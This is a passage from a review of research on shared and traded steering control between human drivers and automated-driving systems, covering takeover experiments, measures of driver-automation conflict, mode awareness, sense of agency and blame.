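A car could also combine the approaches, guiding the wheel lightly in normal driving and disconnecting it in the last second before a crash. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest instead that the motor could stiffen when the automation is confident and soften when it isn't. This would help only if the automation's confidence were justified. Software that mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian may be confident, and the motor would then resist the driver most strongly just when the driver needed to overrule it.

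### Returning control in stages

In the experiments so far, the automation has either failed silently or acted by itself. Many takeovers begin with a warning, and shared control might make these takeovers less abrupt by keeping the motor on for a while after the driver starts to steer.

Van Dintel (2019) tested this with 30 people in a moving simulator for the master's thesis *Highly Automated Driving*, which became a journal article in 2021. The car drove itself at 100 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway while they played a game on a touch screen. A beep and a flashing icon then signalled them to take over and steer round a stationary vehicle, either five or seven seconds ahead. Each person did this ten times with each scheme, for 600 takeovers in all.

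With traded control, the automation switched off completely when the driver braked or turned the wheel with more than 2 N·m of torque. With shared control, the same action stopped the automatic speed control but left the motor guiding the steering. When the driver began to change lanes, the motor helped steer along a smooth path that always took four seconds. The automation kept this reduced authority until the driver switched the system off or went back to automatic driving.

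With shared control, drivers changed lanes with less sideways acceleration and cleared the path of the stationary vehicle earlier. Their position also varied less. Van Dintel measured this variation from each driver's own average path rather than the lane centre, so a motor that guides every lane change along the same curve would reduce it almost automatically.

But drivers passed closer to the stationary vehicle when sharing control, and they steered against the motor more in the five-second cases than in the seven-second ones. This was because they took about two seconds to react, which left three seconds for a lane change that the motor's path spread over four. As they drew level with the obstacle, the motor was still resisting their move into the far lane. Van Dintel recommends a path that adapts to the time available, which might avoid this.

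Drivers hit the stationary vehicle four times with traded control and once with shared control. The difference is probably chance, because these drivers had not reacted in time to the warning and the two schemes were identical until the driver acted. Van Dintel replaced these five cases with averages from the same driver's other attempts, so the worst takeovers are missing from the other measures.

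A logging error also spoiled part of the comparison. In 45 of the 150 seven-second trials with traded control, the warning came two seconds late, and these were analysed as five-second trials. Drivers rated the two schemes about equally useful and satisfying.

Van Dintel cites a 2019 experiment by Kondo and colleagues in which automation returned control gradually, with the motor's strength fading steadily after the driver began to steer. Drivers kept a steadier position with the fade than with automation that switched off at the warning, before they had control of the car. The fade made no significant difference compared with automation that switched off once they began to steer. Much of the benefit may therefore come from waiting for the driver to start steering.

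*Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of CACC* (2024) applies the same idea to speed. CACC, or cooperative adaptive cruise control, lets cars that communicate by radio follow one another closely. When the software transferred authority to the driver gradually, the car's speed swung less than after a direct takeover and there was no hard braking at the start, but the takeover took longer. The method's guarantee that speed changes won't grow from car to car holds only while the driver has less than 32.7% of the authority, a limit that any complete handover exceeds.

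### Takeovers outside the simulator

The case for shared control is weaker if ordinary takeovers are less dangerous than they appear in simulators. In simulator studies, drivers who have just taken over often steer and brake more sharply than usual. Van Dintel cites estimates that their steering can take six to nine seconds to settle by one measure and up to 40 seconds by another.

In *Automation Aftereffects* (2022), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues looked for these effects on a test track. Seventeen Volvo employees followed another car at up to 70 km/h and played a game while their own car appeared to drive itself. A person in the back seat was steering it with a second wheel. After either 4.5 or 14 minutes, the car prompted them to take over. A few seconds later, the car in front moved aside to reveal a row of traffic cones, like those at roadworks, that the participants had to steer through.

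Nobody crashed, and everyone switched off the automation well before the cones. They began steering at about the same time as when they had been driving manually, or earlier, and the longer period of automation did not delay them. They drove slightly faster and accelerated a little harder after automation, but these effects were smaller than in simulators.

The drivers got their warning 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone, while many simulator studies have had drivers approach a broken-down car at more than 100 km/h with far less notice. The drivers had also driven through the cones twice before the automated part began. Pipkorn and colleagues say they can't tell whether the realistic setting or the early warning made the takeovers go well, so the results don't show that simulators exaggerate the danger.

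They also describe an earlier study on public roads, in which all drivers took over safely and were driving steadily again within five seconds, with nothing dangerous happening afterwards. Neither study included shared control or a silent failure, so they don't contradict the 2008 result. But both studies suggest that handing over control works reasonably well when the automation can detect early that it will need the driver.

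### The debate between Abbink and De Winter

Abbink and De Winter draw opposite conclusions from this evidence. Their published debate grew out of ten years of arguing in front of students at Delft, and they sharpened their positions for it.

Abbink blames the well-known problems of automation on the decision to trade control, and points out that the same software can guide a driver's hands instead. He thinks a driver who must be ready to step in at any moment should share control, but that traded control is best once car makers accept responsibility while the automation is driving.

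De Winter replies that drivers who stay involved can still make mistakes. He attributes most of the roughly 1.35 million road deaths each year to human error, and thinks automation's failures should be weighed against the lives it saves. Emergency braking is his best example, because it helps by acting without the driver.

Petermeijer criticizes both Abbink and De Winter. He says Abbink ignores that imperfect automation is also a nuisance with shared control, because the driver has to push against it. He considers De Winter's appeal to human error a fallacy, because the law makes the driver responsible for controlling the car, so the driver gets the blame as long as the car works as designed. Petermeijer also cites survey research in which people said they would accept self-driving cars only if they were considerably safer than human drivers.

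He thinks the two disagree mainly about how soon software will cope with complicated roads. He proposes to resolve this using the time budget, the time between a warning and the moment the driver has to be in control. Like Abbink and colleagues in 2018, he would trade control where the automation can give plenty of notice and share it where it can't. He links this to road complexity, with trading on simple roads and sharing in less predictable traffic. In the most complex city traffic he expects people to drive manually, because even shared control would make too many mistakes.

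This division of the problem is sensible and fits the easy takeovers on the Volvo test track, but a system can also fail without warning on a simple road. The 2008 failure happened on an ordinary curve, and a worn lane marking can cause software errors even on an empty motorway.

The rule also fails when time is very short. When drivers had one second to swerve, disconnecting the steering wheel prevented more collisions than shared control whenever the automation was right, even though this is when drivers should need shared control most. De Winter and colleagues justify emergency braking by arguing that software can easily detect an imminent crash and that braking then does little harm. An emergency swerve is riskier because it can put the car in front of oncoming traffic.

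Petermeijer and his co-authors present their account of which scheme suits which roads as a hypothesis, and they recommend testing it on both complex and simple roads, with identical software behind both schemes, as in Petermeijer's test with the parked car. As an alternative to shared control in the city, they mention trading control while the driver keeps her hands near the wheel. Such a driver would also reach the wheel sooner. An experiment that compares people who are holding the wheel with people who are not can't show how much of the advantage comes from feeling the automation steer and how much from hand position.

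## Experiments on drivers and automation pulling against each other

Participants in several studies of shared steering have complained of "fighting" the system, and drivers annoyed by this conflict may switch the guidance off and lose any benefit from it. Researchers have therefore tried several ways to reduce conflict, but their results depend a good deal on how they measure it.

### Measuring conflict

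Scholtens and colleagues used the simplest rule, counting a conflict whenever the driver's torque and the motor's torque were in opposite directions. They set no minimum, so a light touch counted as much as a hard pull. Zwaan (2018) timed conflicts by the same rule in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, but also averaged the size of the opposing torques. Researchers could instead ignore any torque below a threshold, such as the weakest push a driver would notice.

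These measures can rank the same drives in opposite order. Suppose two people each drive for 100 seconds. Driver A opposes the motor with 0.05 N·m for 60 seconds and with 1.5 N·m for 3 seconds. Driver B opposes it with 0.05 N·m for 10 seconds and with 1.5 N·m for 10 seconds.

| Measure of conflict | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Time with any opposing torque | 63% | 20% |
| Time with more than 0.5 N·m | 3% | 10% |
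| Opposing torque, averaged over the drive | 0.08 N·m | 0.16 N·m |

Driver A has three times as much conflict by the first measure and less than a third as much by the second.

Something similar happened on the road that Zwaan's 14 drivers followed in a simulator, which alternated between a lane 3.6 metres wide and one 2.2 metres wide. They spent these shares of their time in conflict:

| Stretch of road | Time in conflict |
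|---|---|
| Wide straights | 70% |
| Narrow straights | 66% |
| Wide curves | 16% |
| Narrow curves | 0.7% |

The conflicts occurred mostly on straight roads, probably because the reference path there ran exactly down the middle of the lane. Any drift away from the middle, or over-correction on the way back, counted as a conflict even if the driver didn't disagree with the automation. The forces were also small. The average opposing torque was below 0.1 N·m, which is about half a newton at the rim of a 38 cm wheel, or the weight of a small egg.

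The low figure for narrow curves doesn't prove that drivers agreed with the automation there either. In a bend, the motor supplied most of the torque needed to hold the wheel and the driver supplied the rest, so both usually pushed the same way even if the driver wanted a different angle from the one the automation was set to follow. Suppose the reference path requires 30° of steering. At 80% support and normal stiffness, the motor alone holds the wheel at 24°, leaving aside its corrections for lane position. A driver who wants 26° adds a little torque in the same direction, which doesn't count as a conflict. If the wheel is three times as stiff, the motor alone holds it at 28°. The same driver now has to pull back, which counts as a conflict even though the reference path and the driver's preferred angle are unchanged. Drivers spent 30% of their time in wide curves in conflict with the stiffest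 wheel, compared with 11% for the other settings, and Zwaan attributes this to the narrowing of the conflict-free range.

### Paths and timing in curves

Drivers differ in how much they cut a corner, and a controller that follows the middle of the lane will resist those who cut it most. *Reducing conflicts in Haptic Shared Control during curve negotiation* (Scholtens, 2018) cites a 2014 study by Boink and colleagues as evidence that the largest conflicts occur in curves. Boink and colleagues tried to suit the guidance to each driver by changing how far ahead the controller looked and how strongly it corrected errors. This gave different drivers different paths, but none of the paths cut the corner. It also changed the strength of the forces, so a driver might have felt less conflict because the path was better or only because the forces were weaker.

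The four-design-choices architecture avoids that problem by setting the path and the forces separately. Scholtens compared an older controller, which guided the car towards the lane centre, with one that followed an average driver's path and supplied some of the torque for each bend in advance. Sixteen people drove with both at 86 km/h. With the new controller, conflicts were 2.3 times less frequent and drivers applied less than a third of the torque.

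With the older controller, drivers cut the corner and the motor pulled them back throughout the bend. The conflicts that remained with the new controller arose because the motor took drivers further towards the inside than they wanted, and they pushed back towards the lane centre. This happened mainly as they steered into and out of the bend.

Some drivers said the new controller started to turn at the wrong moment, which made it feel untrustworthy. Timing can therefore cause conflict even when the driver and controller would steer along much the same line. At 86 km/h, starting to turn half a second apart puts their starting points 12 metres apart. The fixed four-second lane change in Van Dintel's takeover experiment caused a similar problem.

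The reference path matched the average driver's path much better in right-hand curves than in left-hand ones, yet right-hand curves produced more conflict. Scholtens and colleagues suggest that drivers accepted the path in left-hand curves, despite the poorer match, because it began by cutting the corner, as they intended to do.

The measure of conflict may also explain part of this. Drivers tended to keep to the right of the lane, so they needed less steering than the reference path required in right-hand curves and more in left-hand ones. The measure counts a conflict when the motor helps too much and the driver has to push against it, but not when the motor helps too little and the driver pushes harder in the same direction. It therefore detects excessive help better than insufficient help, which favours a controller whose motor pushes into the bend.

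### Overtake or stay

Disagreements about a manoeuvre are harder to resolve than disagreements about the exact line to steer, because there may be no safe compromise between the two plans. De Winter describes a car whose software plans to overtake while the driver intends to stay in the lane, and the reverse, where the driver wants to change lanes and the software keeps to the current one. In both cases, the driver and the software push against each other until one gives way.

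*Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* (Marcano, Tango and colleagues, 2022) tested a system for handling disagreements between driver and automation on a simulated two-way road. The car caught up with a slow truck that blocked its sensors' view of the road ahead, so the driver had to decide whether to overtake. Thirteen people drove for about ten minutes with each of two systems.

With the ordinary system, the automation switched off when the driver's steering torque exceeded 3 N·m. She overtook without help, then pressed a button to turn the automation back on. With the shared system, the automation withdrew only if there was enough time and a clear enough view to overtake, and it came back by itself once the car returned to its lane. If an oncoming car left too little time, the motor pushed the driver back towards her own lane, and it pushed harder as the risk of a collision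 grew.

Marcano and colleagues concluded that the shared system was safer, and drivers rated it as more usable, useful and satisfying. They credit its longer, smoother transitions. But it also had a display that explained what the automation needed and saved the driver from pressing a button, so we can't tell from the ratings how much drivers valued the steering forces. The ordinary system offered no protection during an overtake, so it was a weak baseline for judging safety.

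The shared system gave way when overtaking looked safe and resisted when it looked dangerous, rather than trying to minimise conflict. This helps only if the software judges the danger correctly. When the automation is plainly wrong, as in the false swerves of Bhardwaj and colleagues' emergency experiment, persuading the driver to give way would reduce conflict but make matters worse.

### The parked car

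In a 2022 test-track study, Petermeijer and colleagues ran the same steering algorithm under shared and traded control and had it pass close to a parked car. The automation worked as designed, but drivers wanted more room. They preferred pushing against the motor to taking over, although de Winter and colleagues expect both to annoy some people enough that they stop using the system.

This comparison is fairer than most because both schemes used the same algorithm. If the shared version had followed a better path, we couldn't tell whether drivers preferred the sharing or the path. A plausible explanation for the result is that passing a parked car takes only a few seconds, and drivers would rather push against the automation for that long than lose it and have to turn it on again. With the gentle lane-position feedback in Zwaan's simulator at its softest setting, a driver would have to resist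 a steady 0.15 N·m to stay half a metre further out.

Drivers might choose differently if the motor were stiffer or if they had to resist it for longer, for example past a kilometre of roadworks. They were also choosing between two nuisances.

### Fitting the path to the driver

If drivers dislike being pushed onto someone else's path, one remedy may be to guide them along their own. Scholtens tested this with the same 16 drivers. On the first day, they drove manually through ten curves, and she fitted a driver model to each person's path. They returned 7 to 11 days later and drove in four conditions: manually, with the older controller, with the new controller following the average path, and with the new controller following their own fitted path.

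The individual path did not significantly reduce conflict, driver torque or steering activity compared with the average one. Drivers rated the individual version as more useful and satisfying than both the older controller and manual driving, but did not clearly rate the average version above either. The ratings of the individual and average versions did not differ significantly, so this is only weak evidence that personal paths help.

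The experiment was not a strong test of the idea, because on the second day the individual paths did not match people's manual driving significantly better than the average path did. The model assumed that everyone entered a bend from the middle of the lane, but drivers were on average 41 cm off centre shortly before left-hand curves. A model that allowed for this might produce a clearer result.

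On a scale from −2 to 2, one driver gave the individual version the maximum for satisfaction and the average version 0.2, saying that the average one seemed to intervene while the individual one felt really nice. Others preferred the average path even when it did not match their own driving. People may also drive differently once they have guidance, which would soon make a path fitted to their manual driving out of date. Scholtens suggests limiting how far the path can adapt, so that the motor does not help a driver who habitually cuts corners dangerously.

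### Softer wheels and better displays

Zwaan kept the path the same and varied the steering wheel's stiffness, comparing two adaptive wheels, which stiffened near a lane line, with a permanently soft wheel and a permanently stiff one. Both adaptive wheels produced smaller opposing torques than the stiff wheel on straights and in wide curves.

The adaptive wheels kept opposing torques low mostly by being soft. The average stiffness of the version that stiffened in both directions was only 2% above the minimum on wide straights and 46% above it in narrow curves, while the stiff wheel was always at three times the minimum. The permanently soft wheel kept opposing torques about as low. With the adaptive wheels, though, drivers made fewer steering corrections on the narrow road, which suggests that the added stiffness steadied them.

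Drivers' ratings did not differ significantly between the four wheels, and their comments suggest that opposite reactions cancelled out in the average. Some drivers disliked the reference path and disliked it more when the wheel was stiff, while others were comfortable with the path and preferred a stiffer wheel. Zwaan concludes that stiffness controls how large conflicts are, while how often they occur depends almost entirely on how well the path matches the driver.

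In both experiments, researchers reduced the measured conflict without clearly improving drivers' opinions of the system. With 14 or 16 people, a modest improvement could easily go undetected. The measures may also give too much weight to pushes that drivers barely feel and too little to the few that bother them.

Showing drivers what the automation is about to do might prevent some conflicts. Vreugdenhil and colleagues tested a similar display, but it showed the car's predicted path rather than the path the automation intended. On straight roads, drivers reversed the steering wheel 0.34 times a second with guiding forces alone, 0.21 times with the display alone, and 0.18 times with both. Most of the reduction from adding the display to the forces therefore came from seeing the car's predicted path.

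The experiment did not measure opposing torques. Its reference path included the swerve around every obstacle, so drivers had little reason to disagree with the automation. Vreugdenhil and colleagues propose drawing the automation's intended curve beside the car's current one so that drivers could see the gap. They also warn against clutter, because some participants said the existing lines drew their eyes away from the distance and toward the road just ahead.

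### Changing the plan when the driver pushes

All these remedies leave the automation's plan unchanged while the driver resists it. Researchers at the steering manufacturer JTEKT and the Swiss university EPFL developed a system that revises the plan instead (Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023, *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving*). They compare the driver and the automation to two people carrying a desk, who use the forces they feel through it to decide who leads and which way to go.

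The system works at three levels. The lowest lets the driver and the motor act on the steering wheel together without switching the automation off. The middle level sets how the motor responds to the driver, depending on whether the situation calls for cooperation or resistance. The highest uses the driver's steering to alter the planned path, so that the motor stops opposing a sustained push. Shoji, Nakade and colleagues (2023) say that a driver only has to hold, steer and release the wheel.

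The researchers tried the system in a real car with production steering hardware and report that it let "several drivers" steer smoothly and with less effort. This is a useful demonstration that the system works outside a simulator, but it is not much evidence that drivers in general would prefer it, particularly as JTEKT is developing the technology as a product called Pairdriver. The design also assumes that something else has already decided whether the motor should cooperate or resist, and that decision is the difficult part in the overtaking case.

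### Can software predict what the driver wants?

A system that waits for the driver to push can respond only after a conflict has begun. Some researchers want software to infer from the driver's behaviour that she is about to change lanes, and to adjust the path before she feels any resistance. The earlier review by Marcano and colleagues found that including a model of the driver helps reduce conflict at the wheel, though researchers had tested few such systems in real vehicles.

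De Winter replies that the prediction of human intentions "can never be perfect", so some conflict is inevitable. He is right, and the errors could be more frequent than a high accuracy figure suggests. If a driver changes lanes 20 times in an hour and the software predicts 95% of these changes, it will resist one of them. Suppose it also makes a prediction every ten seconds and wrongly predicts a lane change in 1% of the roughly 340 intervals when she is staying in her lane. It will then start to guide her out of her lane three or four times an hour. Making the software more cautious about predicting lane changes would reduce these false starts, but it would then resist more of the changes she wants to make.

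Conflicts between the driver and the automation are not a decisive argument against sharing control, because they can be minor. If the wheel resists only weakly and the automation changes its plan after a brief push, one resisted lane change an hour may be acceptable. The same error could be dangerous with a stiff motor in heavy traffic. Abbink also argues that the automation can learn from each correction and adjust its future paths. On this view, a conflict provides the information that the prediction lacked, although the driver has to put up with it at least once.

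Better prediction of what the driver wants can remove conflicts over preferences, such as how much to cut a corner. Even perfect prediction could not resolve conflicts over facts, which depend on how well the driver and the software each perceive the traffic. Suppose the software correctly predicts that the driver is about to change lanes. It should resist her if there is a motorcycle in that lane, but not if it has mistaken a shadow for one, and the prediction doesn't help it tell these cases apart.

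### When conflict is useful

Advocates of shared control rely on conflicts over facts to alert drivers to the automation's errors. If designers removed every conflict by making the motor follow the driver, that warning would be lost, and the automation could no longer help when the driver made a mistake.

A push has to be fairly unusual to work as a warning, though. Suppose a driver notices 50 pushes in an hour, and one of them signals a dangerous mistake. Each push then has a 2% chance of being important, and she will probably learn to steer through them. If a better path and a softer wheel eliminate 45 of the harmless pushes, the chance rises to 20%. Reducing trivial conflict could therefore make the remaining conflict more informative.

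The driver also has to respond correctly, and she can feel from the force that she and the automation disagree, but not which of them is right. In one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments, drivers often resisted a motor that was steering them around obstacles they could not see. The experiments by Scholtens, Zwaan, and Vreugdenhil and their colleagues can't show whether fewer trivial conflicts would help people judge better, because the automation never made a serious mistake.

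## Experiments and surveys on who drivers think is steering

A driver has to know that the automation is on before she can judge whether a push from the wheel is right. Abbink expects shared control to improve her mode awareness, because she can feel what the automation is doing throughout a journey. De Winter expects confusion, because the forces can be too faint to feel when she and the automation agree. De Winter and colleagues add that she may feel nothing when she holds the wheel loosely, or when she lifts her foot from a guiding accelerator pedal to coast towards a traffic light.

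### What a driver can tell from a quiet wheel

De Winter is right that the forces can be faint. With the stiffest wheel in Zwaan's simulator, a driver steering 2° away from the automation's target would feel a torque of about 0.05 N·m. At the rim of a 38 cm wheel, that is a force roughly equal to the weight of five sheets of paper.

A driver also learns very little from a wheel that isn't pushing, since the automation might be steering the same way she is or might be off. Suppose the system is on for 95 minutes out of 100, and she feels no force for 90% of that time. She then feels no force for 90.5 minutes in total, and the system is off for only 5 of them. Feeling no force raises the chance that the system is off only from 5% to 5.5%.

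She might find out in the next bend, where the motor normally supplies part of the torque. In the earlier example of a 30° turn with 80% support, holding the wheel without that support would suddenly take five times the effort. The after-effects that Petermeijer and colleagues measured show that a bend is a bad place to find out.

A driver has to look at a status light to know whether the system is on. Abbink's prediction is more plausible when the driver and the automation disagree, because the driver can then feel that something else is turning the wheel.

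De Winter and colleagues also describe mode errors, in which a driver does what would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Letting go of the wheel is harmless when the automation can hold the lane by itself, but dangerous when it only assists. Such errors are more likely when a system has many modes and switches between them on its own. Shared control could reduce the number of switches, since the automation stays on while the driver steers. But in some designs the wheel stiffens or softens with the level of danger, which gives the driver another change to keep track of.

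### How a misread wheel becomes a hazard

Monkhouse's (2022) thesis, *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, traces how confusion of this kind could lead to a crash. It adapts STPA, a method for identifying accidents caused by poor interaction between people, machines and their surroundings as well as by broken parts. Monkhouse first lists the relevant driving tasks and records who performs each one, who monitors it and who keeps it safe. Monkhouse then examines what would happen if a steering or braking action were missing, unwanted, badly timed, or too long or short, and finally how each of these failures could arise.

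One example is a highway assistant modelled on an Alfa Romeo system. It keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver holds the wheel lightly. The driver remains mainly responsible for avoiding obstacles and noticing lane closures, so the driver and the assistant both steer the car, but for different reasons.

In one scenario, the driver sees an object in the road far ahead. She feels the wheel move and assumes the car has detected the object and is steering around it, when it is only adjusting its position in the lane. She does nothing, and the car continues towards the object.

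This scenario is awkward for Abbink, because she feels the automation's action clearly and is misled by it.

In another scenario, the driver nudges the wheel by accident and the software treats this as an override. The lane centring switches off while she still believes it is on, so nobody is steering. The driver and the automation might also steer in the same direction at once and turn the car too far.

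Monkhouse recommends specifying how hard and for how long a driver must push to cancel the system, and making its state obvious at all times.

Monkhouse uses "shared control" more broadly than the strict definition, since this assistant switches off when the driver steers. Cooperative steering stays on when the driver steers, so it would prevent the accidental cancellation, but the driver could still misread a movement of the wheel. The analysis identifies what could go wrong but doesn't estimate how often, so it can't show which scheme is safer.

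### A missed motorcyclist

George and colleagues tested both schemes with 24 participants, who wore virtual-reality headsets and steered at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-way country road with oncoming traffic, repeatedly overtaking slower vehicles. At some point on each automated drive, the car began to steer into the path of a motorcyclist, as if its sensors had missed him. It gave no warning and would hit him unless the driver intervened.

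After one manual drive, each person did four drives with each scheme, in random order. Under traded control, the automation yielded control when the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 N·m and began to take it back once the torque had stayed below that level for one second.

The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the results typically varied.

| Measure | Traded control compared with shared | p-value |
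|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 1.33 longer | below 0.001 |
| Highest torque from the driver | 0.57 higher | below 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.35 shorter | 0.03 |
| Conflict in steering torque | 0.10 lower | 0.42 |
| Distance from the automation's path | 0.10 lower | 0.48 |

Drivers who shared control therefore reacted sooner, kept a larger margin from the motorcyclist and never had to push as hard. George and colleagues found no evidence of a difference in conflict, although they had expected sharing to reduce it.

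The large difference in reaction time is less convincing because the researchers detected reactions differently in the two schemes. They recorded a reaction under shared control when the driver and motor began to push in opposite directions, and under traded control when the driver's torque reduced the automation's authority. A driver already holding the wheel will oppose the motor as soon as it moves, perhaps before she has noticed anything wrong. Drivers with traded control had a reason to hold the wheel loosely, because even a light push switched the automation off. Some of the early reactions recorded under shared control may therefore have been only resistance from a firm grip.

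Time to collision is better evidence that sharing control helped, because it doesn't depend on how the researchers defined a reaction. The difference in time to collision was much smaller, but a firm grip may itself be useful if it keeps the car away from a motorcyclist while the driver works out what is happening.

The traded version was also unusually crude. Its torque threshold was about a tenth of the 2 N·m in van Dintel's takeover experiment, and it had no audible warnings or takeover requests. If a driver relaxed her hands for a second, the automation would start steering again. Four people complained of having to readjust after abrupt takeovers. The shared version was simple too, with a fixed path that never adapted to the driver. George and colleagues say that neither version represented the state of the art and that they chose both to produce contrasting experiences.

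The experiment also did not test whether people stop paying attention when automation seldom fails. The researchers had told participants that the system might cause collisions, and it failed eight times in about 14 minutes. All the participants were between 23 and 36 and came from the student and research community at one university.

### Feeling understood by a fixed path

After each automated drive, participants rated how much control they had felt, how well they and the car had understood each other, and how responsible they had felt. George and colleagues predicted 15 links between these ratings and behaviour but confirmed only one: people felt less understood by the car on drives with more conflict. This result (p = 0.001) would remain significant even after a strict correction for testing 15 links.

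The car was following a recorded path, so it wasn't responding to drivers' intentions. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning may be enough to make drivers feel understood. That could make a car more pleasant to drive, but it could also lead drivers to expect the car to respond to their intentions when it can't.

People felt more in control on drives where they reacted later, the opposite of the prediction. George and colleagues suggest that late reactions need bigger corrections, which may feel more like steering. The link between later reactions and feeling in control has a p-value of 0.014 and would not be significant after the same statistical correction, so it may be due to chance.

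Drivers rated sharing higher for control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. These comparisons favour Abbink, but they were exploratory. The researchers had made no predictions about them and did not correct for the number of tests. They also never asked drivers, at a given moment, whether the automation was steering. A direct test of mode awareness would need that question, preferably with the system off some of the time.

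### Measuring the sense of agency

Psychologists have studied a related feeling, the sense of agency, for much longer. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people how much control they felt, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) point out in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate them differently, even if they felt equally in control in all of them.

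An indirect method uses people's perception of time. In the classic experiment, a participant watches a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds and presses a key whenever she likes. A tone follows a quarter of a second later, and she reports where the hand was when she pressed the key or heard the tone. When people cause the tone themselves, they perceive the key press as later and the tone as earlier than when either happens alone, so the interval between them seems shorter. The effect disappears if the movement is involuntary.

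This measure is harder for participants to influence by guessing what the researcher wants, but it suits driving badly because it requires a gap between an action and its effect. A delay between turning the wheel and the car responding would itself disturb the driver. The measure is also noisy, and findings conflict on whether it measures the same thing as ratings.

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both methods with a simulated aircraft. To avoid another plane, participants had to choose a new heading, enter it and confirm it. The researchers automated more and more of these steps, until participants only watched. As automation increased, participants felt less control and perceived a longer interval before the success feedback. Either the person or the computer did each step alone, so the results show what happens when automation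 takes over parts of a job, not when both steer at once.

### Feeling in control with a tenth of the authority

*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) reports the clearest experiment on continuous joint control. Sixty people, in two groups of 30, used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar, while the computer removed a fixed share of their error. At 90% automation (α = 0.9 in the blending formula), for example, a person whose own aim was 100 pixels off would see the cursor only 10 pixels off.

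With 33% automation, people felt more in control than when they had full control. Between 80% and 90%, their ratings did not differ significantly from those for full control. They felt less in control only at 95% and above, although they still thought they were performing better.

Ueda and colleagues conclude that a small contribution may be enough to maintain an operator's sense of agency. If so, most people couldn't tell from that feeling whether they had all the authority over steering or a tenth of it. The participants' joystick didn't push back, and the computer always had the exact position of the bar's centre, so they never had to resist a mistake by the computer.

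The researchers hadn't told participants about the help, but this may not fully explain such results. Wen and colleagues describe an earlier game in which players' sense of agency rose when a computer ignored their mistaken commands. Another research group later found the same effect in people who knew about the assistance.

A similar pattern appeared in a driving simulator study by Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021), *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*. Another car cut in 30 metres ahead of the participant and suddenly slowed. In half of the trials, the participant's car started to brake by itself after 0.1 seconds, whereas people usually need about 0.7 seconds to reach the pedal. The 19 drivers, all young men, had not been told about the assistance. They felt equally in control of their speed with and without it, and rated their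 own driving higher with it.

Those drivers may have mistaken the car's actions for their own. They used ordinary screens, a gaming wheel and pedals, so they could not feel the braking as they would on a road. Even so, the result shows that a driver can have a strong sense of agency but poor mode awareness. She may feel fully in control because the automation does exactly what she intends, and for the same reason fail to notice that it is on.

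### When the automation pushes

Drivers might be less likely to overlook the automation's contribution if they can feel its force. Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*, tested this with 22 people who moved a handle towards one of three targets. A motor pushed the handle towards the correct target, pushed it towards a wrong one or did nothing. Its force peaked at 10 newtons. On a 38 cm steering wheel that would be about 1.9 N·m, much stronger than ordinary lane-keeping guidance.

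People rated their sense of agency highest without any force, at 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.68 with the correct force and 0.56 with the wrong one. Only the difference between no force and the wrong force was statistically significant. Endo and colleagues emphasise that people felt more agency when the motor helped than when it hindered, but that difference fell just short of significance.

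The results for the time measure were even weaker. People watched a cursor follow the handle after a delay and estimated how long the delay was. On average, they underestimated it by 78 milliseconds with the correct force, 56 with no force and 47 with the wrong force. The direction of the force had no significant overall effect, and the pattern disappeared at the longest delay.

The review by Wen and colleagues describes another simulator study, in which the automation corrected the steering only when the car was leaving the road. Drivers still felt less agency than in manual driving, probably because they could easily detect the corrections. In the braking experiment, by contrast, the help matched what drivers were already trying to do.

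In *Virtual Co-Embodiment* (2019), two people controlled a single virtual body in varying proportions. When both were trying to touch the same sphere, participants with no control at all still felt some agency over the body's movements. But matching goals don't guarantee a sense of agency. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), a robot's commands were blended with the user's, and giving the robot more autonomy improved performance but reduced the user's sense of agency.

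One explanation is that a robot can pursue the right goal by a route the user wouldn't have taken. Wen and colleagues cite a study of remotely operated construction machinery in which operators kept a strong sense of agency when software helped them follow a good path, but lost much of it when the software steered towards the goal instead.

These experiments suggest a trade-off for designers of shared steering. A gentle push that matches the driver's intention preserves her sense of agency but is easy to miss. If she clearly notices the push, she knows that the automation is on but loses some of that sense of agency.

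### Who gets the blame

George and colleagues found no significant difference in responsibility ratings between sharing and trading control, although a driver who feels less in control may also feel less responsible. Ratings were fairly high for both, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to intervene whenever the car behaved unsafely.

In the written comments, one driver said they felt less responsible when the shared wheel forced certain moves, and another said they felt less responsible under traded control, when they were no longer physically steering. Each reaction came from a single driver, so the comments don't show how common either one is.

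Other people may judge a crash differently from the driver. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car with both a human and a machine driver killed a pedestrian. When only one driver had made a mistake, respondents blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less.

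In 2022, Beckers and colleagues asked people who was to blame when partial automation suddenly failed and the car crashed. De Winter and colleagues report that respondents blamed the driver rather than the manufacturer or the legislator, and say the driver could in principle have prevented the crash by staying aware of the situation. George and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that people blame drivers even for crashes the drivers could not have prevented. Both descriptions can be true if automation makes it unrealistic to expect constant attention, which is Abbink's complaint about traded control.

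Both studies involved cars in which one party drives and the other is supposed to step in, so they don't show how people would judge a driver whose hands were on a wheel that a motor was also turning. Observers might blame her more because she was visibly steering, even if the motor had been too strong for her to resist. An investigator would then need a record of the torque applied by the driver and by the motor, since the angle of the wheel alone can't show which of them turned it.

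### Meaningful human control

Blame studies describe how people assign responsibility, while meaningful human control is a standard for designing systems so that someone can fairly bear that responsibility. George and colleagues explain that the standard has two conditions. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the relevant people, such as a driver's wish to give a cyclist more room. Tracing requires responsibility for that behaviour to be traceable to at least one person.

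Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned these conditions into four properties that designers can work towards:

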